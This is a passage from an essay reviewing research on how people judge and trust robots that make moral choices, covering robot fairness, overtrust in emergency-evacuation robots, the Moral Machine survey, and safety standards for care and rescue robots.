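Right after the explosion, before anyone had explained it, ratings of the partner's ability fell the most. Ratings of its benevolence then returned to their starting level if the partner blamed its sensor, but fell further if it said it had put the mission first. Studies could therefore disagree about which failure is worse partly because some measure the reaction to the harm and others measure the reaction to the reason for it.

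The pattern was the same for the robot and the human. This doesn't fit the idea that people judge machines by results and humans by intentions, since these students cared about the robot's reasons as much as the soldier's. Kox and colleagues caution that both partners were figures on a screen, which may have hidden a difference in how people respond to robots and humans. The explanations also differed in more than the reason they gave. The partner that blamed its sensor also admitted that it had failed, which the researchers think may have worked as an apology, while the partner that made a choice admitted only that it had exposed the student to danger.

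The choice in this experiment resembles the fire robot's. Suppose firefighters later reach someone in Room A alive, and she learns that the robot went to Room B because the expected number of survivors was 0.9 there and 0.8 in her room. The explanation is honest and the rule is defensible, but the robot still put her second. She may trust it less than if a faulty sensor had missed her, so the fire service would look better to her if it blamed the sensor.

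She might not act differently, however. The students liked the partner less when it chose to endanger them, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

### Help that favours one side

The bomb endangered only the student, but in the two-room fire the robot gives one person something it denies another, and people may react to the unequal treatment as well as the loss. Claure, Narcomey and colleagues (2026) studied this with physical robots and the video game *Space Invaders* in *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*.

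In the first experiment, 40 people each competed against a robot player while another robot helped both sides shoot down enemies. They rated the fairness of this help from 1 to 5. The average was 3.35 when the robot helped both sides equally throughout a two-minute round, 2.34 when it favoured one player in the first minute, and 2.63 when it did so in the second. Returning to equal help did not significantly raise the rating, which was 1.92 after a minute of favouritism and 2.22 after the next minute of equal help.

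The players the robot favoured did not rate it as significantly fairer than the players it neglected did. This offers some hope that owners will recognise when a robot is being unfair by putting them first. But the loser was another robot, the bonus for winning a round was a dollar, and with 40 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The second experiment used 36 pairs of people, each trying to reach their own target score for a two-dollar bonus. Before playing together, each person watched the robot follow one of four policies in a practice game:

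- It helped both players equally.
- It helped whichever player was well behind.
- It favoured the participant.
- It favoured the other player.

Claure and colleagues counted the first two policies as unbiased, since neither favours a particular person. They asked each participant how the robot would behave in the real game. This predictive expectation affected judgments of fairness.

Once they knew who had won a bonus, people who had expected an unbiased robot rated their robot's fairness at 3.85 if it was unbiased and 2.11 if it was biased. Among people who had expected bias, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.66, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who expected fairness therefore reacted more strongly to bias, but only after they knew the outcome.

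Most people seem to start out expecting fairness. Of those who had watched the robot help both players equally, 83% expected it to do so again, but only 6% of those it had favoured expected it to keep favouring them. The robot announced its policy before each game, so openness about the bias was not enough to make it seem fair.

These experiments measured fairness, not trust, although Claure and colleagues cite other work in which people trusted biased robots less. If the pattern carries over to rescue, it matters who people think the robot is for. People would presumably expect a fire service's robot to be impartial, so a hidden rule that favoured the chief's relatives would cause outrage, especially once the deaths were known. People might tolerate favouritism more from the fisherman's own lifeguard robot, because nobody expected it to be impartial. They may also consider it fair for a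 robot to help whoever is worst off, as in triage, even though this treats people differently.

### Following a robot that has already failed

All these ratings come from people with time to think. In an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people had to decide whether to follow a robot while a smoke alarm was going off, and their opinion of the robot seemed to matter very little to their decision.

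In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room without knowing what the research was about. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and drove around in circles. In the meeting room, the volunteers completed a survey and read an article. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

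*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried worse failures with more volunteers, bringing the total to 42. Some saw the robot stop moving and heard that it had broken down. In one version, it directed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the exit they knew, according to Gizmodo. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

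These results surprised the researchers because people had behaved differently in on-screen simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had found in those simulations that people could lose much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the robot could regain trust with an apology or a promise to do better, but only if it offered this when asking people to follow it again, not straight after the mistake.

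Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, later described another virtual evacuation in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). The robot either led people to an exit or pointed them towards another robot further on. Some participants had seen it make a mistake, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

| What participants saw | Followed a robot that led them all the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
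|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Here an earlier mistake did reduce the number of people who followed a leading robot, though the crowd had a larger effect. In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual-reality maze with a drone and took its advice so rarely that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis. So people do not follow robots in every setting. The physical experiment had real smoke in a real corridor, but it was also small, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's group, describes the influence of people's attitudes to automation, and of the cause of the emergency, as still a matter of speculation.

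People may follow a robot without trusting it much. The volunteers had a few seconds to decide, and a robot built for emergencies might have had information about where the fire was. Gizmodo defends them on similar grounds. Georgia Tech reports the researchers' suggestion that the robot had become an "authority figure". *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 paper, suggests that people in danger may also hand over responsibility for the decision. These explanations don't require the volunteers to have thought well of the robot, and they would apply about as well to people following a stranger in a high-visibility jacket.

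People can even go along with a robot they suspect is dangerous. *Piggybacking robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether students would let a robot into secure university dormitories. Of those who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 87% let it in, and they were just as likely to do so as the other students.

People's statements about trust are therefore a poor guide to their behavior. Wagner reports that recordings of people's movements in evacuation experiments often conflict with their accounts of what they did. The high trust ratings for robots that refuse dangerous orders have the same limitation, because the raters only read about the refusals and did not work with a robot that refused their orders.

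But the evacuation experiments don't show that moral expectations are unimportant. The robot had got lost or broken down, which gave people reason to doubt its ability, but it had not favoured anyone or lied to them. Nobody had to decide whether to follow a robot that had earlier abandoned someone to help its owner. The 2024 result suggests that this might discourage people from following it more than a wrong turn would.

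People also have more time to act on their distrust in the care case. The father sees the robot every day, and if he finds a sedative in his soup, he can stop eating what it cooks. Someone in a smoke-filled corridor may follow the fire robot even if she thinks its rule for choosing rooms is unjust, because nothing else there seems able to lead her out. A fire service would therefore learn very little about whether people accepted the rule by counting how many followed the robot.

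## Whether robots should be built to do what people expect

If watching people follow a robot doesn't show whether they accept its rule for choosing rooms, the fire service will have to ask them. It will then have to decide how much weight to give their answers, including any it finds objectionable.

### Reasons to follow public opinion

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, give a practical reason for building robots to do what people expect. Even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should behave in emergencies, their work would be useless if the public disliked the answer and refused to use the cars. Similarly, a city that expects outrage over a rescue robot's choices may decide not to buy one, and then perhaps nobody would enter either room to rescue people.

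This argument gives influence to whoever can reject the robot. In the care case, that is the daughter, who can send it back if it annoys her. Her neighbour can't, so a manufacturer that worried only about acceptance would have much more reason to please her than him.

The neighbour has a better claim under a different argument, that people exposed to a risk deserve a say in it. Awad and colleagues write that engineers and ethicists should not settle the principles for self-driving cars by themselves, because the wider public has to share the roads with the cars. Similarly, the neighbour has to share a staircase with the robot, and people in a burning block can't choose which fire service comes. But this argument supports consulting people more clearly than it supports doing whatever most of them want.

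### Reasons not to

A majority can be prejudiced. In the Moral Machine, an online survey about crashes, people tended to spare characters of high social status over those of low status, and fit people over overweight ones. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Few people would defend a fire robot that passed by a homeless man to rescue an executive. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ask what would happen if such a survey asked people to choose between black and white victims. The results might well show a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars.

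Even an unprejudiced majority can be wrong, and a survey shows only what people think. A defender of surveys could reply that if people in very different countries share a moral intuition, anyone whose theory contradicts it should explain why. That seems fair for convictions that people keep after thinking them over, but less so for answers they click on a website. Awad and colleagues say only that policymakers should know what the public prefers, even though those preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy.

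### Sparing the young

The Moral Machine website collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each user saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and chose between two outcomes, for example hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing the car's passengers. The website varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and status, among other things, so that Awad and colleagues could estimate how each affected users' choices.

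Users most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so users choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Of all the human characters, only criminals were spared less often than old men and old women.

A year before the survey appeared, Germany published official rules that conflict with this. A former constitutional judge chaired the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members were lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that the transport ministry adopted the commission's recommendations.

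| Choice | What Moral Machine users preferred | What the German rules say |
|---|---|---|
| A human or an animal | The human | Protect the human |
| More people or fewer | More people | Programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" |
| A young person or an old one | The young person | Cars must not distinguish by age |
| A woman or a man | The woman, by a smaller margin | Cars must not distinguish by gender |

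The conflict over age may be partly a product of the survey, because the Moral Machine gave users no way to say that age should not matter. Bigman and Gray tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants had to choose whom a car should save, and their answers closely matched those in the Moral Machine. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. Among those forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those who had the equal option preferred it. When the choice was between children and elderly people, about 80% preferred equal treatment.

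In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the answer options. The first two described killing one group to save the other, while the third described only treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording of the third would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality was at least 16 points lower on half of the questions, although the participants were also different.

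Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after finishing, had set a slider for each preference, where the middle meant equal treatment. On age, most still leaned towards the young. On social status, the most common setting was the middle, even though the same users' choices had favoured high-status characters. So people seem to reject their own bias about status when they can see it, but whether they would reject a preference for children is still uncertain.

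### A child and an old man

Suppose a boy is in one room of the burning building and an 80-year-old man is in the other, and each has a 60% chance of surviving if the robot reaches him. A robot that followed the majority preference in the Moral Machine would go to the boy. A robot that followed the German rule would have to decide some other way, such as by going to the nearer room or tossing a coin.

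The German rules are for cars, which may kill someone who would otherwise have been safe. The Ethics Commission thought that such a killing was always wrong, even to save several people. It suggested that the answer might be different when several people are already in danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible. It would then seem reasonable to require the choice that leads to the fewest deaths. The fire robot's situation fits that description well, but the members could not agree and asked for more research. The passage is about the number of people saved and does not relax the ban on using age.

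The commission's reason for allowing cars to minimise casualties helps to explain why age is different. Before an accident nobody knows who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those who are later sacrificed under it. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, and the reasoning resembles Barnett's argument about the two islands. A rule that favours the young is not in everyone's interest, because the old man knows in advance that he will lose. Since everybody is young once, the rule may even out over a lifetime for a child born in the building today, but it does little for a man who was already 78 when the fire service bought the robot.

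However, a strict ban would also lead to deaths. The German rule covers "physical or mental constitution" as well as age, and a person's constitution affects their chance of survival. In the earlier example with unequal odds, suppose the two people in Room A have the poorer chances because they are frail. A robot that must ignore frailty would consider only the number of people in each room and go to A. On average, one more person would die over ten such fires as a result.

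A fire service could compromise by letting the robot consider how the fire has affected people, such as whether they are still breathing, but not their age. Old people would still fare somewhat worse, because smoke may overcome them sooner, but the robot would not pass them over for having fewer years left.

The service would still have to defend this to parents. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They did not test this prediction. The risk of a backlash is a good reason to explain the rule before a fire, but a weak reason to adopt a rule the service thinks is unfair.

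Preferences about age were also much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries that included Japan than in one that included France and much of Latin America. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore have to make an old man's chances of rescue depend partly on where he lived.

### The robot or its programmers

Public opinion can also depend on whether people are judging the robot or the engineers who built it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults the mine dilemma, in which diverting a runaway train kills one miner and saves four. Each person read one of four versions and answered yes or no to whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

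| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, deciding what to program | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The 5.6-point gap between the repairman and the robot on the second question could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). But mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot lowered support by 10.4 points (*p* = 0.008), and asking what the engineers should program lowered it by 13.4 points (*p* = 0.001). Neither version differed significantly from the repairman, although the one asking what the engineers should program came close (*p* = 0.058).

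On permissibility, the programmed robot scored significantly lower than both the repairman and the robot in the story that didn't mention programmers (*p* of about 0.03 for each). The engineers scored about 8 points lower than both, a difference of borderline significance. Some answers look contradictory. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 thought it should happen anyway, perhaps because they saw it as a wrong that somebody had to commit.

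Every robot has programmers, so the second and third versions describe the same machine and differ only in what they draw readers' attention to. Chen and Xie conclude that designers could build a robot to do what people think a human should do in its place, what people think a robot should do, or what people think engineers should program it to do.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the difference. People might forgive a repairman's single desperate decision but still dislike the engineers' policy, because engineers write a rule for every future accident and have plenty of time to think about it. Or people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. When participants explained their answers, 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot raised that objection, compared with 7.6% for the robot without programmers and 5.6% for the engineers. The engineers' version had the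 least support but drew this objection least often, which slightly favours the policy explanation. A language model sorted participants' explanations, and Chen and Xie treat that part of the analysis as tentative.

In the mine scenario, the choice of target makes no practical difference, because about two-thirds or more of the participants wanted the train diverted in every version. It could matter where opinion is more evenly divided. If 55% of people wanted a robot to do something, a drop of 13 points would leave 42% in favour of programming it to do so.

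The third target seems the most suitable for a fire service. Its staff have to decide what to program, and after a death an inquiry would soon establish who had programmed the robot. But Chen and Xie studied a robot that kills one person to save others. They did not ask about a rule for choosing which room to enter, and people may object less to engineers who write such a rule.

### How far to trust the stories

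Differences of this size should not influence a design much, because small changes to a story can produce larger ones. Scheutz and Malle asked people whether it was wrong to leave the switch alone and let the four miners die. Among people who judged the repairman first, 14% said it was wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot for the same thing. That 21-point gap came from the order of the questions and is bigger than any gap in Chen and Xie's table.

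Preferences that appear across different methods, such as the preference for saving more people, deserve more confidence. That preference was popular in the Moral Machine, on the sliders, in the boat experiments when everyone was equally guilty or innocent, and in Bigman and Gray's first study even when participants could choose equal treatment. The preference for sparing people who obey the law was also fairly consistent. With the more neutral wording, 53.1% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it, which is consistent with the dislike of rescuing drunk boaters.

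None of this research could compare people's answers with their reactions to a real choice by a robot. Real cases would differ in ways that probably matter. The Moral Machine's users always knew who was a child, but a robot in smoke might mistake a crawling adult for a child. After a real fire, the victims would have names and relatives, and nobody could prove that the person in the other room would have lived. Chen and Xie add that yes-or-no questions do not show how strongly people feel, and that a written story leaves out the robot's voice and appearance.

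The stories are probably a fair guide to what people will complain about but, as the evacuation experiments suggest, a poor guide to what they will do.

### Whose views are missing

Older people, who are the most likely to live with a care robot, hardly appear in these surveys. Chen and Xie used quotas to match the American population by age, sex and ethnicity, but only about 20 of their participants were aged 75 to 84 and one was older. Each of the four versions of their story therefore had about five readers aged 75 or older. Bigman and Gray recruited 328 Americans over 58, short of their target of 467. Scheutz and Malle's participants were 34 on average.

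Age is only part of the problem, because an 80-year-old who fills in online surveys for money is probably healthier and more comfortable with computers than one who needs help getting out of bed. The Moral Machine regularly presented old people as possible victims but was far less reliable at collecting their views. Awad and colleagues say that its users chose to take part and probably resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to buy driverless cars early. They found that both older and younger users preferred to spare the young, but this is little evidence of what frail people who never visited the website would prefer.

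Giving the few old participants extra weight would not fix this, because five people can't represent millions. Researchers would have to go to old people, as they did for the interviews in Finnish care homes and the ACCOMPANY focus groups. Those studies were small and contained little about people with dementia, who may be the least able to object to what a robot does.

If the main reason for consulting the public is that people exposed to a risk deserve a say, this gap is more serious than an ordinary sampling error. A rule that favoured the young would disadvantage old people based on surveys that mostly asked younger people.

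### What law and standards already settle

The main safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), already covers harm to visitors, so designers do not need a survey to find out whether a care robot may injure one. The standard requires manufacturers to look for hazards from wrong autonomous decisions and to consider "other exposed persons" as well as users. They must protect any human, so the neighbour counts as much as the father does. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a relative ordering the robot to keep a visitor out seems foreseeable.

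The standard does not settle whose wishes the robot should follow. It defines a "user" as either the person who operates the robot or the person who benefits from it, so both the daughter and her father qualify. It also does not apply to medical devices, so a robot that gives out sedatives may fall outside it. *Personal care robots*, a consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, states that the standard does not cover "ethical issues". The Ethics Commission, however, used care robots as a comparison and said that patients must keep the right to decide whether to take their medicine. Most people in the nursing experiments also preferred this.

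ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the standard's new edition, extends coverage to professional service robots and has a section on autonomous decisions and actions. It still excludes robots for "military or public force" use. That presumably means police robots, but a fire service would want to check whether its robots are excluded too. In June 2026 the new edition was a final draft awaiting approval, according to ISO's page.

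Standards like this are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but European law on machinery is binding. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for manufacturers, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to a note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act in July 2026. Machines that use AI will no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission is to write health and safety requirements for them under the Machinery Regulation instead, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It is not yet known how far those requirements will cover a robot's decisions.

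The ISO standard mainly covers harm that a robot causes, so it is much more useful for the doorstep case than for the corridor case. It defines a "safe state" as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard. A fire robot that stopped between the two rooms and did nothing would be in a safe state under that definition, even if everyone in both rooms died.
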